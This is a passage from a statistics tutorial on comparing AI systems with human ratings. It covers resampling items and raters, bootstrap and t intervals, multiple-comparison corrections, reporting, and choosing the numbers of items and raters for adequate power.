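| *Correct value for new items and new raters* | *0.101* |

The crossed scheme matches the correct value here partly by luck. It makes the rater term too small by 0.0016 and the residual term too large by 0.0015, so the two errors nearly cancel.

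Owen mentions a possible correction, which is to also run an ordinary bootstrap and subtract twice its variance. With 50 raters, this changes the standard error from 0.048 to 0.045, and the correct value is 0.046. With five raters, the correction removes the error that was offsetting the effect of the small panel, so the standard error falls to 0.087.

For truly nested data, McCullagh's calculations support the earlier advice to resample items and keep all their ratings. This makes the variance too small only by a factor of (N − 1)/N. The same applies to batches. In the earlier design with ten batches of five raters, the correct standard error is 0.055. Resampling whole batches with replacement and keeping their contents unchanged gives 0.052, while also resampling the items and raters within them gives 0.083. Resampling only whole batches is therefore better for analysing a finished study,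 and it requires batch labels but not rater identifiers.

*Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) proves that the pigeonhole bootstrap becomes accurate as the numbers of items and raters both grow, for averages and for many statistics that depend smoothly on the distribution of ratings. This result does not help with a panel of five raters. Accuracy against a majority vote is also not a smooth statistic. Resampling raters makes the vote noisier too, because five draws with replacement from five raters include only 3.4 different people on average.

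### Small panels

Drawing three times from three raters can produce only ten different panels: each rater once, one rater three times, or one of six combinations in which one rater appears twice and another once. Running 10,000 resamples repeats those ten panels with different items.

The factor of (R − 1)/R arises because a panel's members are less spread out around their own average than around the population's average. The shortfall when an analyst resamples five ratings has the same cause. The table applies the factor to the running example with 200 items.

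| Raters | Possible panels | Rater variance captured | Correct standard error | Crossed scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 67% | 0.127 | 0.118 |
| 5 | 126 | 80% | 0.101 | 0.101 |
| 10 | 92,378 | 90% | 0.076 | 0.079 |
| 20 | 69 billion | 95% | 0.059 | 0.062 |

With three raters, the range of resampled averages is a bigger problem than a standard error that is 7% too small. Each rater has a 1 in 27 chance, or 3.7%, of filling all three places in a resample. This is more than the 2.5% cut from each end, so with many items the middle 95% of resampled averages runs from the lowest rater's average to the highest. If raters' leans are symmetric, this range misses the true value in 25% of studies instead of 5%, because all three raters fall on the same side of the population's average. The *t*-test on raters' averages avoids this by requiring a difference of 4.30 standard errors.

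Random weights can replace the ten panels with a smooth range of results. In *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order*, Owen and Eckles (2012) give every item and every rater an independent random weight with mean 1 and variance 1, then weight each rating by the product of its item and rater weights. The method extends to three or more factors, such as items, raters and repeated outputs, although with three factors it can overstate the residual variance sevenfold. Smoothing the results adds no information about raters outside the sample. With three raters, exponentially distributed weights capture 50% of the rater variance, compared with 67% for ordinary resampling.

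Drawing more raters than took part makes the raters' contribution to the variance look too small. Pandita and colleagues drew up to 100 raters per item. From the 123 people in DICES, 100 draws include about 69 different people. They also repeated the experiment with DICES cut to five raters, so 100 draws used each person about 20 times. In the running example, drawing 100 times from a panel of five would make the raters' contribution to the variance appear to be 0.0003, when it is really 0.008. Such a simulation shows how 100 raters would respond if the whole population held exactly those five people's opinions. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that oversampling a finite pool is a poor substitute for collecting more ratings. To analyse a finished study, an evaluator should draw as many raters as took part.

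### How medical imaging handles a few readers

Researchers in medical imaging have long compared two systems using small panels of readers, in a design called *multi-reader multi-case*. *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis* gives the typical size of such a study as 4 to 10 readers, 25 to 100 patients with the disease and 25 to 100 without it. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* reported in 2014 that the US Food and Drug Administration required this design for evaluating products before they reach the market. Readers see the cases in random order, often with at least a month between two readings of the same case so that they do not remember it. People who evaluate AI systems rarely leave such a gap between a rater's two judgements.

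Some imaging studies use the crossed scheme. *Comparison of the low‐contrast detectability of two ultrasound systems* drew 30 images and six readers with replacement 10,000 times, so that the result would apply to other images and readers. Resampling six readers captures five-sixths of the reader variance.

A more common approach, the Obuchowski–Rockette method, resamples only the cases and handles the readers with a formula. Hillis and Schartz use it in their planning software. For two AI systems, the steps are:

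1. For each rater, compute the difference between the systems on the chosen metric.
2. Divide the variance of these R differences by R.
3. Resample the items and recompute all R differences each time. Find how strongly the differences for each pair of raters vary together, and average this covariance over all pairs.
4. Add the results of steps 2 and 3 to get the variance of the mean difference, then use a *t*-distribution with degrees of freedom adjusted for the small number of raters.

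In the running example with five raters and 200 items, step 2 gives 0.00896 on average and step 3 gives 0.00125. The total, 0.01021, equals the correct variance. The method keeps all of the rater variance because step 2 uses the sample variance with R − 1 in the denominator. It works for metrics more complicated than a mean, as long as each rater's data yield a separate value. For panels of fewer than about ten raters, it is better than resampling the raters. A metric that relies on a majority vote has no separate rater values for step 1, so the crossed scheme is the fallback.

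This is still current practice. *Effect of Image Enhancement Filters on the Detection of Periapical Radiolucent Lesions* (October 2026) treated both readers and cases as samples. For the cases it used the *jackknife*, which meant leaving out each of the 56 cases in turn and recalculating the result.

The analysis also has to match the design of each comparison. *Clinical Performance of Contrast-Enhanced Mammography Versus Breast MRI* (February 2026) makes two comparisons. The same four readers judged both types of mammogram, so their severity cancels when those are compared. It doesn't cancel when mammography is compared with MRI, because four different readers judged the MRI scans.

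### What resampling the questions leaves out

Analysts who resample only the items need to limit their claim to variation among items. *Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence* does this well. One of its analyses resampled 122 mammography exams and found that AI assistance improved readers' accuracy, and the paper describes that result as significant "with respect to variations in the difficulty level of the cases".

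*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the omission can matter. It compared OpenEvidence, a specialised tool for doctors, with Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. In the study, 149 physicians made 1,156 blind comparisons between pairs of answers to 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence. The main measure was the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. When physicians saw only the text of the answers, OpenEvidence scored +24.7 for accuracy, with a 95% interval from 18.4 to 30.8.

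Feng and colleagues obtained this interval by resampling questions together with all their ratings. It covers the chance that other questions from the same platform would have favoured a different system, as well as the noise in individual judgements. But each physician made about eight comparisons, and resampling by question treats these as unrelated, even though a physician who liked OpenEvidence's style may have favoured it in all of them.

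To check this, the researchers kept the questions fixed and resampled the physicians. The result for OpenEvidence was almost identical, at +24.6 with an interval from 18.4 to 30.7. Individual physicians' leanings matter less here than in a crossed study because 100 physicians took part in the text-only condition and each made only a small share of the comparisons.

Neither analysis resampled questions and physicians together, but the two published intervals can be used to bound the combined uncertainty. Each implies a standard error of about 3.2 points. Adding the two variances gives a standard error of about 4.5, which should overstate the total because the sum counts the noise in individual judgements twice. The interval would then run from about 16 to 33, still far from zero.

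The results for the other systems changed more. Claude's accuracy score fell from −1.5 to −7.5 and became statistically significant. Changing the unit of resampling should affect the interval but not the estimate, so the two analyses must have differed in some other way. The four systems' scores add up to zero in the main analysis but to −10.4 in the analysis by physician. They must add up to zero when every pairing has equal weight, because one system's win is another's loss.

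The likely cause is a missing adjustment. OpenEvidence appeared in 742 of the 1,156 comparisons, so each of its rivals faced it about 47% of the time instead of a third. The main analysis reweights the comparisons to correct for this. Without that correction, the scores would add up to about −10, close to the published total. Claude's significant result therefore probably reflects how often it faced the strongest system rather than the physicians' leanings. OpenEvidence's score hardly depends on the adjustment, since it faced its three rivals about equally often.

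Resampling the physicians who took part also cannot show how those who declined would have voted. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians on the study's behalf, and 1.8% responded. About half of those who took part already had OpenEvidence accounts. These users gave it an accuracy score of +33.8 and non-users gave it +22.6, so a panel with a different mix would have produced a different average. OpenEvidence's accuracy score was also lower on 187 questions from HealthBench, a public benchmark, at +14.1, which is below the lower end of the interval for questions from its own platform.

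## Build a confidence interval and read it beside the p-value and effect size

Resampling gives thousands of estimates of the difference between the systems, and an analyst can turn them into a 95% confidence interval in several ways. These methods give nearly the same interval when there are plenty of items and raters, but when there are few, one method's interval can include zero while another's excludes it.

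### Four intervals from the same resamples

Suppose systems A and B get the same average rating on 16 of 20 items, and A averages two points higher on the other four, so the mean difference is 0.4. Each item has its own raters. The analyst resamples whole items 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the resampled mean differences run from 0.1 to 0.8.

- The *percentile interval* uses those two values directly: 0.10 to 0.80.
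- The *reverse percentile interval* flips them around the observed difference. The resampled differences reach 0.3 below 0.4 and 0.4 above it. If the observed difference misses the true one in the same way, the true difference could be up to 0.4 lower or 0.3 higher, which gives 0.00 to 0.70.
- The *t interval* is the observed difference plus or minus a multiple of its standard error. The 20 item differences have a standard deviation of 0.82, so the standard error is 0.82/√20, or 0.184. The multiplier for 20 items is 2.09, and the interval is 0.02 to 0.78.
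- The *bootstrap-t interval* estimates the multipliers from the data. For each resample, the analyst subtracts 0.4 from the new difference and divides by that resample's own standard error. The middle 95% of these ratios run from −3.00 to 1.78. The interval is 0.4 − 1.78 × 0.184 to 0.4 + 3.00 × 0.184, or 0.07 to 0.95.

Three of the intervals exclude zero and the fourth ends exactly at zero. The paired permutation test described earlier gives p = 0.125 on the same data, because only four items differ and 2 of the 16 ways of swapping the systems' scores on those items give a result as extreme as the real one. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that a two-sided 5% test is significant exactly when the matching 95% interval excludes zero. That holds when the test and the interval use the same standard error and assumptions, so a p-value from one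 method can contradict an interval from another.

None of the four methods can account for items unlike those in the sample. If B were far better on 14% of all items, a sample of 20 would include none of those items about 5% of the time, and no resample drawn from it would include them either.

### When each interval fails

The percentile interval is too narrow in small samples. Hesterberg (2014) explains in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* that this happens because resampled data are slightly less spread out than the population and because the method ignores uncertainty about the spread. He calculates the combined effect for an average of normally distributed data and the more extreme percentiles that correct for it.

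| Units resampled | Actual coverage of a "95%" interval | Percentiles to use instead of 2.5 and 97.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85% | 0.10 and 99.90 |
| 10 | 90% | 0.86 and 99.14 |
| 20 | 93% | 1.59 and 98.41 |
| 40 | 94% | 2.03 and 97.97 |
| 80 | 94% | 2.26 and 97.74 |

*Coverage* is the share of repeated studies in which the interval contains the true value. A unit is whatever the analyst resamples, so 1,000 ratings from five raters count as five units if the analyst resamples raters. With five units, even intervals built from corrected percentiles have poor coverage.

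The percentile interval also doubles any bias. This affects distance metrics when the analyst resamples the ratings within each item, because the interval then surrounds a difference that has shrunk twice, first because K is limited and again because of the resampling. The reverse percentile interval handles this kind of bias well, but keeping each item's ratings intact avoids the second shrinkage.

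With skewed data, the reverse percentile interval is asymmetric in the wrong direction. In the example, a few large wins for A produce a long upper tail. If the sample contains too few such items, both the average and its standard error are too small, so a good interval should extend further above the average than below it. The bootstrap-t interval does this. The reverse percentile interval extends further below, and Hesterberg advises against using it in practice.

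The ordinary *t* interval does not correct for skewness. For strongly skewed data from an exponential distribution, Hesterberg finds that the *t* interval needs about 5,000 observations before the error rate on each side is within 10% of the intended 2.5%. The percentile interval needs about 2,400 and the bootstrap-t about 100. However, the *t* interval is more accurate than the percentile interval for samples of up to about 34 observations.

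The bootstrap-t needs a standard error for every resample, and this causes two problems. In the example, about 1% of resamples contain none of the four items on which A wins, so their standard error is zero and the ratio is infinite. For a metric without a standard error formula, the analyst has to run a second bootstrap inside each resample. With 1,000 resamples at each level, that takes a million calculations.

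### Coverage with few items or few raters

Bootstrap percentile intervals are unreliable for accuracies and win rates close to 100%. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, simulated a classifier that was right 95% of the time. The 95% percentile interval contained the true value in only 66% of samples of 20 texts and 38% of samples of 10 texts. Most of these failures come from perfect scores. A sample of 10 texts contains no errors 60% of the time, and every resample of a perfect sample is also perfect, so the interval has no width and excludes the true value of 95%.

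The audiology evaluation described earlier has this problem. The AI scored higher in all 58 cases, so a bootstrap would give an interval from 100% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which for a perfect score runs from n/(n + 3.84) to 1, or 94% to 100% with 58 cases. For metrics like F1 that have no such formula, Anglin adds one invented observation of each outcome before resampling, which brought coverage back to about 95%.

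Grouped data also make intervals too narrow. When between 5 and 50 people each wrote about 30 texts, an interval that ignored who wrote what covered the true value only about 65% of the time. Resampling people while keeping each person's texts together improved coverage, but it stayed below 90% with fewer than 20 people. With 20 people, adding the invented observations raised coverage to 91.7%, and also resampling the texts within each person raised it to 94.7%.

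That last result seems to conflict with the earlier advice to resample only the top level. Resampling the texts as well as the people counts the texts' noise twice, but with few people the added width happens to offset the narrowness of the percentile interval. With only three texts per person, resampling both made the intervals too wide, and Anglin recommends resampling people alone.

*Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* reports how often confidence intervals for crossed data contained the true value across 1,000 simulated datasets per setting. In its main normally distributed case, the bootstrap interval did so 92.9% of the time with five clusters and 94.0% with ten. With five clusters, one formula-based interval did so only 65.3% of the time.

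Similarly, in the running example with five raters and 200 items, the crossed scheme's standard error is right on average, but its percentile interval has coverage of only about 92%, estimated with a normal approximation. The interval is much too narrow when the five raters happen to agree closely. *Bootstrap with Clustering in Two or More Dimensions* (2017) finds that the ordinary bootstrap does not clearly improve on a normal approximation for such data. The bootstrap-t, which divides each resampled mean by its own standard error, consistently brings false-positive rates closer to 5%.

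For a mean difference with a small panel of raters, the safest choice is therefore a *t* interval with Hillis and Schartz's adjusted degrees of freedom. In the running example, the multiplier is about 2.54 and the standard error is 0.101, so the interval for an observed difference of 0.1 is −0.16 to 0.36.

### The lowest p-value and the narrowest interval

An evaluator with a fixed number of ratings might choose K to get the lowest p-value or to get the narrowest interval. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita and colleagues simulated both. For each metric, they took the smallest total number of ratings that gave p ≤ 0.05 and found the best K by each criterion. These are the results in the August 2025 preprint for the Stanford toxicity data at a perturbation of 0.3:

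| Metric | Total ratings | K with the lowest p-value | K with the narrowest interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2,500 | 1 (p = 0.012) | 1 (width 0.050) |
| Total variation | 1,000 | 120 (p = 0.015) | 5 (width 0.067) |
| Wins | 2,500 | 1 (p = 0.012) | 1 (width 0.050) |
| KL divergence | 1,000 | 200 (p = 0.022) | 100 (width 0.085) |

The pattern for widths was similar across all ten datasets, five based on real ratings and five invented. The interval for wins was narrowest at K = 1 in all ten datasets, and the interval for accuracy was narrowest there in nine. For total variation, the narrowest interval came at K between 1 and 10, and for KL divergence at 80 or 100. Pandita and colleagues used reverse percentile intervals, which did not affect the widths because they are always as wide as percentile intervals.

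The preprint's text is inconsistent about the intervals for wins, which improve up to K = 300 in one passage but widen as K increases in another. The tables support the second passage. The tables are also inconsistent with each other about effect sizes. With one rating per item, accuracy and wins are the same calculation, because A wins an item only when it matches the single human label and B does not. The table of lowest p-values gives a difference of 0.040 for both metrics on the toxicity data, but the table of narrowest intervals gives 0.117 and 0.728, also at K = 1 and with the same number of ratings. At least one of those two values must be wrong, so the effect sizes in that table are unreliable.

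For accuracy, K = 1 (one rating per item) gives the narrowest interval because an item yields one right or wrong verdict per system, however many people rate it. A budget of 2,500 ratings therefore gives 2,500 verdicts per system at K = 1, but only 25 if the ratings are collected on 25 items. KL divergence needs a larger K because zero counts make it vary widely when each item has few ratings.

Total variation is where the two criteria conflict most. The width of an interval measures only the uncertainty in the difference, whereas a p-value compares the difference with that uncertainty, and K changes both. The earlier example with mean absolute error shows how. Ratings on an item have a standard deviation of 0.2, system A matches the raters, and system B's responses are 0.05 too high on every item. With 1,000 human ratings in total and as many responses from each system:

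| K | Items | Expected difference in error | Width of 95% interval | Difference ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.027 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.008 | 0.028 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.015 | 0.031 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.028 | 0.039 | 2.9 |

Going from K = 1 to K = 100 widens the interval by about half but makes the difference eight times larger, so the evidence against equality is strongest where the interval is widest. The narrow interval at K = 5 accurately estimates the difference detectable with five ratings, but for most purposes the quantity that matters is the 0.05 by which B is off.

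Korn and Welty's advice to use more than ten raters per item is based on p-values. Choosing the number that gives the narrowest confidence interval in the same simulations would instead mean using ten or fewer raters for total variation and one for accuracy. The p-value is a better guide than interval width for choosing between systems, because a narrow interval doesn't help identify the better system when the difference between them has shrunk too.

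But the lowest p-values also come from very few items. 1,000 ratings cover only eight items when K = 120. The simulator can repeatedly draw new items from a known distribution, while an evaluator has to estimate the variation between items from those eight. By Hesterberg's reasoning, a 95% percentile interval from eight items covers the true value about 89% of the time, even if the item differences are normally distributed. Eight items are also unlikely to represent everything users ask.

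### Reading the three results together

A trivial difference can have a small p-value. Owen found a gap of 0.02 stars between Netflix ratings on Sundays and Tuesdays, and its p-value is tiny. The confidence interval runs from roughly 0.015 to 0.025 stars, and even the top of that range would not matter to someone choosing a film. To make this judgement for two AI systems, an evaluator has to decide what difference would matter, preferably before seeing the results.

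When the p-value is large and the interval is wide, the study is inconclusive. The running example with five raters gives p = 0.37 and an interval from −0.16 to 0.36. If a difference of 0.2 points would justify switching to A, these data are compatible with a difference large enough to justify the switch, a difference too small to justify it, and a slight preference for B.

A narrow interval around zero can support a claim that the systems are practically equal. The evaluator first sets a margin, say 0.05 points either way, and makes the claim only if the whole interval falls inside it. This is risky with distance metrics because they can shrink the difference between systems when K is small. In the table above, a typical result at K = 5 is a difference of 0.008 with an interval from about −0.006 to 0.022. That interval is well inside the margin, even though B's responses are 0.05 too high.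 The conclusion holds only for errors measured against five ratings per item. An evaluator who wants to claim more should use a larger K or a measure that doesn't shrink, such as the signed difference.

Sometimes the winner depends on the metric. In the earlier two-comment example, B won on accuracy and A won on the distances. Both results can be true, so more data would not resolve a disagreement like this. The evaluator should pick the metric that fits the intended use before seeing the results, and report the others as secondary.

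An interval for the average also does not show how far individual raters differ. In *Strategy-first synthesis planning for complex natural products* (2026), ten raters compared key steps in chemical syntheses from the SynthEx system with those in the published literature. On all four rating scales, the raters' individual estimates of the difference between the two varied by more than the overall difference, and at least one rater's estimate had the opposite sign to the overall result. Agreement on individual items was only 0.13 to 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study correctly resampled raters to build its intervals, but with only ten raters, a percentile interval is likely to be somewhat too narrow. Even a perfect interval would describe only the average preference in the pool, so a reader who wants to know what the next rater will prefer needs the ten separate estimates.

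### Several systems or several metrics

Each additional test adds another chance of a false positive. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. Testing all six pairs at the 5% level produced at least one false positive in 19.2% of simulations. The rate would be 26% if the six tests were independent, but pairs that share a model tend to give false positives together.

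The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with six tests and an overall level of 5%, each test needs p < 0.0083. This reduced the rate in the simulation to 4.2%. *Holm's method* gives the same protection and never finds fewer differences than Bonferroni. The analyst sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5, and so on, stopping at the first one that misses its threshold. Tukey's test is designed for comparing all pairs when the data are balanced and the errors are independent.

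On real data, Mandujano Reyes compared six language models, which makes 15 pairs. Five pairs were significant without correction, and three were significant with either Bonferroni or Holm correction. One of those three, Mistral-7B-v0.1 against Yi-6B, missed the 0.0033 cutoff (p = 0.0034) when he used a mixed-effects model instead of paired tests. Two reasonable analyses with almost identical evidence therefore put that pair on opposite sides of the cutoff, which is a good reason to publish the p-value itself.

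Intervals need the same correction. With 15 pairs, the Bonferroni correction requires 99.67% intervals, which are about 50% wider than 95% intervals. The running example with fresh raters for each item had a 95% interval from 0.007 to 0.193. If it were one of 15 comparisons, the corrected interval would run from about −0.04 to 0.24.

Bonferroni is often too strict for several metrics on the same ratings, because the metrics rise and fall together. A permutation test can account for this. For each pattern of swapped labels, the analyst standardises the difference on every metric and keeps only the largest. A metric is significant if its real standardised difference exceeds 95% of those maxima. Naming one primary metric in advance is simpler and needs no correction. Trying several values of K, or several resampling schemes, and reporting the lowest p-value raises the chance of a false positive,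 just as trying several metrics does.

Correcting for multiple tests does not fix a standard error that is too small. In the emoji benchmark, many pairs stayed significant after correction, but none did once the analysis treated the raters as a sample.

### What to report

Many papers give no measure of uncertainty. In an informal search of psychology articles that used language models and reported precision, recall or F1, Anglin found that fewer than half gave a standard error or confidence interval. An interval without the details of the study is little more useful than no interval. The crossed version of the running example has the same N and K as the nested one but more than twice the standard error, and readers can tell the two apart only if the report gives the number of different raters and the design. K belongs in the report too, because it affects the size of a difference on a distance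 metric.

The report should give the exact p-value, such as "p = 0.035", rather than "p < 0.05". A permutation test never gives a p-value of exactly zero, because the observed result counts as one of the permuted results. For a two-sided test, Hesterberg doubles the smaller of the two one-sided p-values, because the distribution of permuted results may not be symmetric.

For the crossed version of the running example, a complete report would contain:

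| What to state | Running example |
|---|---|
| Items (N) | 200 |
| Ratings per item (K) | 5 |
| Different raters (R) | 5 |
| Design | Crossed: every rater judged every item |
| Units resampled or treated as samples | Both items and raters |
| Metric | Mean of A's score minus B's, on a 5-point scale |
| Raw difference | 0.10 points |
| 95% interval and method | −0.16 to 0.36, *t* interval with 5.2 degrees of freedom |
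| Exact p-value | 0.37, two-sided, one comparison |

If the report also makes the narrower claim about these five raters, it needs a second interval (0.008 to 0.192) and a second p-value (0.033), both labelled as treating the raters as fixed.

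## Set the number of items and raters when comparing average ratings

The crossed study in the running example gave a confidence interval of −0.16 to 0.36, too wide to tell which system is better. An evaluator can avoid this by calculating beforehand how many items and raters the comparison needs. For average ratings, it is usually better to add new items and raters than to collect repeated ratings of the same item.

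### Why one rating per item is best when items are free

In a nested design, K fresh raters judge each item. The average difference on item *i* is

0.1 + itemᵢ + average of K rater terms + average of K residuals

Extra raters don't change the item term, but they average out the other two. The rater and residual variances together make up the *within-item variance*, which is 0.04 + 0.96 = 1.00 in the running example. One item's average therefore has a variance of item variance + within-item variance/K. The overall difference averages N independent items, so

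Var(D) = (item variance + within-item variance/K)/N

If the budget allows B ratings, then N = B/K and the formula becomes

Var(D) = (K × item variance + within-item variance)/B

Raising K can only increase this variance, so one rating per item gives the smallest error. With 1,000 ratings in the running example:

| Ratings per item (K) | Items (N) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.035 |
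| 2 | 500 | 0.039 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.047 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.059 |

Rating a new item averages out the noise between raters just as well as rating an old item again, and it also averages out the variation between items. With five ratings per item (K = 5), an evaluator needs 1,800 ratings to match the precision of 1,000 ratings with one per item (K = 1).

In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove a similar result for comparing the accuracy of two binary classifiers. The result doesn't extend to every metric. In simulations by Pandita and colleagues, many ratings per item worked better for metrics that compare whole distributions of labels.

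### When items cost money

New items are rarely free. A specialist may have to write each prompt, and both systems have to respond to it. The total cost is

N × (item cost + K × rating cost)

For a fixed total, the variance of the mean difference is proportional to

(item variance + within-item variance/K) × (item cost + K × rating cost)

Multiplying this out gives one term that grows with K (K × item variance × rating cost) and one that shrinks (within-item variance × item cost/K). Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

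K = √[(item cost/rating cost) × (within-item variance/item variance)]

If an item costs as much as four ratings, then K = √(4 × 1.00/0.25) = 4 in the running example. *Efficient design of partially nested randomized trials* (Candel and van Breukelen, 2026) uses the same formula to choose the number of patients per therapy group.

The table shows what a budget worth 1,000 ratings buys at that price.

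| K | Items | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.079 |
| 2 | 167 | 0.067 |
| 4 | 125 | 0.063 |
| 8 | 83 | 0.067 |
| 20 | 42 | 0.085 |

Any K from 2 to 8 keeps the standard error within about 6% of the minimum, so a rough estimate of the costs is enough. The exact number also matters little in a medical example from *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency*, where each patient costs 60 and each measurement costs 10. The cheapest adequate study takes four measurements per patient and costs 8,400, but taking three raises the cost to only 8,640.

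*Optimizing cost-efficiency in mean exposure assessment* gives the general rule of measuring as many subjects as possible, once each, unless subjects are expensive to recruit or differ little from one another. In the running example, ratings vary four times as much within items as between them, so two ratings per item are better than one if an item costs more than half as much as a rating. The cost of a rating includes reading time, because every new rater has to read the item.

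If only 200 prompts are available and the claim is about the wider population of prompts, extra raters can't bring the standard error below √(0.25/200), or about 0.035.

### How many ratings give 80% power

Candel and van Breukelen give the usual link between variance and power:

(true difference)²/Var(D) ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² = 7.85

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided 5% test and the 0.84 from 80% power. To detect a difference of 0.1, the standard error must therefore be no larger than 0.1/2.80, or 0.036. In the nested design, this takes

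N = 7.85 × (0.25 + 1.00/K)/0.1²

| K | Items | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 981 | 981 |
| 2 | 589 | 1,177 |
| 5 | 353 | 1,766 |
| 10 | 275 | 2,747 |

(I calculated the number of ratings before rounding the number of items.) Raising the power to 90% requires 34% more items. Halving the difference to be detected to 0.05 requires four times as many, so the choice of target difference usually affects the number of items more than the choice of K does.

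The study should be designed to detect the smallest difference that would change a decision. An evaluator who plans for a larger difference may miss a real one or overestimate it. According to *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, significant results from small studies tend to overstate the true effect. In the earlier study with 200 items and five fresh raters per item, only observed differences above 0.093 are significant, and these average about 0.13 when the true difference is 0.1. At 80% power, the average significant difference is 0.11.

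### A shared pool needs a minimum number of people

The nested calculation assumes that nobody rates more than one item. When people rate many items, the variance can't fall below rater variance/R, as the crossed-design formula showed. Even with unlimited items, the number of raters must therefore be at least

R = 7.85 × 0.04/0.1² = 31.4

That means 32 people, or about 34 for a *t*-test. If the analysis treats five raters as a sample, no number of items gives 80% power to detect a difference smaller than about 0.25 points.

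A panel of 32 raters would need more than 11,000 items, so a practical study needs more raters. Giving each rater different items also helps. The table shows the total number of ratings that gives 80% power under each arrangement.

| Raters | Everyone judges the same items | Each rater judges different items |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40,000 | 4,410 (110 each) |
| 50 | 28,400 | 2,550 (51 each) |
| 100 | 29,700 | 1,380 (14 each) |
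| 200 | 47,400 | 1,130 (6 each) |

Giving each rater separate items saves so much because the raters cover far more items between them. It also simplifies the analysis, because when no two raters share an item, a *t*-test on the raters' averages accounts for variation across both raters and items.

Steen and Markert found the same pattern in simulations based on their ratings of summaries. For the same number of judgements, studies always had more power when each annotator judged separate documents than when several annotators judged the same ones. With 100 documents and three judgements per summary, power dropped sharply when only a few annotators made all the judgements.

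Recruiting and training people also costs money, and the square-root formula can take this into account when setting how many items each person rates. If recruiting one person costs as much as ten ratings and items are free, the best number is √(10 × 1.21/0.04), or about 17, where 1.21 is the item variance plus the residual variance. The study then needs about 88 people and 1,500 ratings.

Language models that act as judges have the same limit. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, had nine models score the answers of 42 systems from 0 to 5. On questions from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, the reliability of a single judge's scores could not exceed 0.60, however many questions the benchmark contained. Among the six current-generation judges, the ceiling was 0.80. With one of the nine judges and unlimited questions, the smallest statistically significant difference ranged from 0.40 to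 1.09 points across four sets of questions, while the median improvement in a sample of 60 published comparisons was 0.28. Anand's thresholds are 1.96 standard errors, so a true difference of that size would reach significance only half the time. Thresholds for 80% power would be 43% higher.

Changing the task can be cheaper than adding judges. When Anand had the models pick the better of two answers instead of scoring them, their bias towards particular systems almost disappeared and the ceiling rose to 0.986. However, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Human raters may respond differently, but a pilot could compare the two formats.

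### Estimate the variances from a pilot

The calculations so far have assumed that the variances are known. A pilot can estimate each variance separately only if several raters judge the same items. Suppose 10 raters each score both systems on the same 30 items, which gives 300 rating differences.

1. Calculate the average difference for each item and for each rater.
2. From every rating difference, subtract its item's average and its rater's average, then add the overall average. Square the results, add them up and divide by (30 − 1) × (10 − 1) = 261. This is the residual variance.
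3. Take the variance of the 30 item averages and subtract residual variance/10. This is the item variance.
4. Take the variance of the 10 rater averages and subtract residual variance/30. This is the rater variance.

If the estimates happened to equal the true values, their approximate 95% confidence intervals would be:

| Component | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Between items | 0.25 | 0.12 to 0.53 |
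| Between raters | 0.04 | 0.002 to 0.21 |
| Residual | 0.96 | 0.81 to 1.15 |

The pilot estimates the residual variance well but the rater variance poorly, because it includes only ten raters. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* gives the same warning about estimates based on few raters or few prompts. Here the interval for the rater variance implies that the main study needs a minimum of between 2 and 163 raters, and about 9% of such pilots would give a rater variance estimate of zero or less. Even a pilot with 30 raters judging 30 items would leave an interval from 0.014 to 0.098, and it would use almost as many ratings as the whole main study at K = 1.

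A pilot is even less useful for estimating the difference between the systems. In this one, the standard error of the mean difference is 0.125, larger than the true difference of 0.1.

A simpler pilot is enough if the main study will collect one rating per item from a different person each time. The sample size then depends only on the total variance of a rating difference, 1.25, and the evaluator can estimate that from 100 people who each judge one item. *Estimating the sample size for a pilot randomised trial* describes a way to allow for error in such an estimate, which is to plan with the upper end of a one-sided 80% confidence interval:

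planning variance = pilot variance × *k*/χ²

Here *k* is the degrees of freedom (99 for 100 people), and χ² is the 20th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with *k* degrees of freedom. For 99 degrees of freedom this is about 87, so an estimate of 1.25 becomes 1.42 and the main study needs about 1,116 items instead of 981. The drawback is that 80% of studies planned this way are larger than necessary, by up to 50% after a small pilot, according to *Sample size requirements to estimate key design parameters*.

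An evaluator can also update the planned number of items and raters during the main study. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* describes such *internal pilots* but notes that nobody knows when an interim estimate is stable enough to use. The update should use only the variances, because stopping as soon as the difference between the systems becomes significant would raise the false-positive rate.

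A pilot can also show which part of an evaluation to expand. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) used 30 questions from MMLU, a knowledge benchmark, to plan the rest of an automated evaluation. Questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, so the plan was to add the remaining 170 questions first, then vary the prompt wording. A strategy that only added questions stopped improving once all the questions had been used.

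### Test the plan against worse values

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* recommends calculating power for a range of plausible values instead of a single best guess. This table shows power across such a range for two of the earlier plans, using a normal approximation. In both plans, each rater judges different items.

| What changes | 50 raters, 51 items each | 100 raters, 14 items each |
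|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 80% |
| Item variance doubles | 77% | 75% |
| Rater variance doubles | 59% | 69% |
| Residual variance doubles | 69% | 62% |
| All three double | 51% | 51% |
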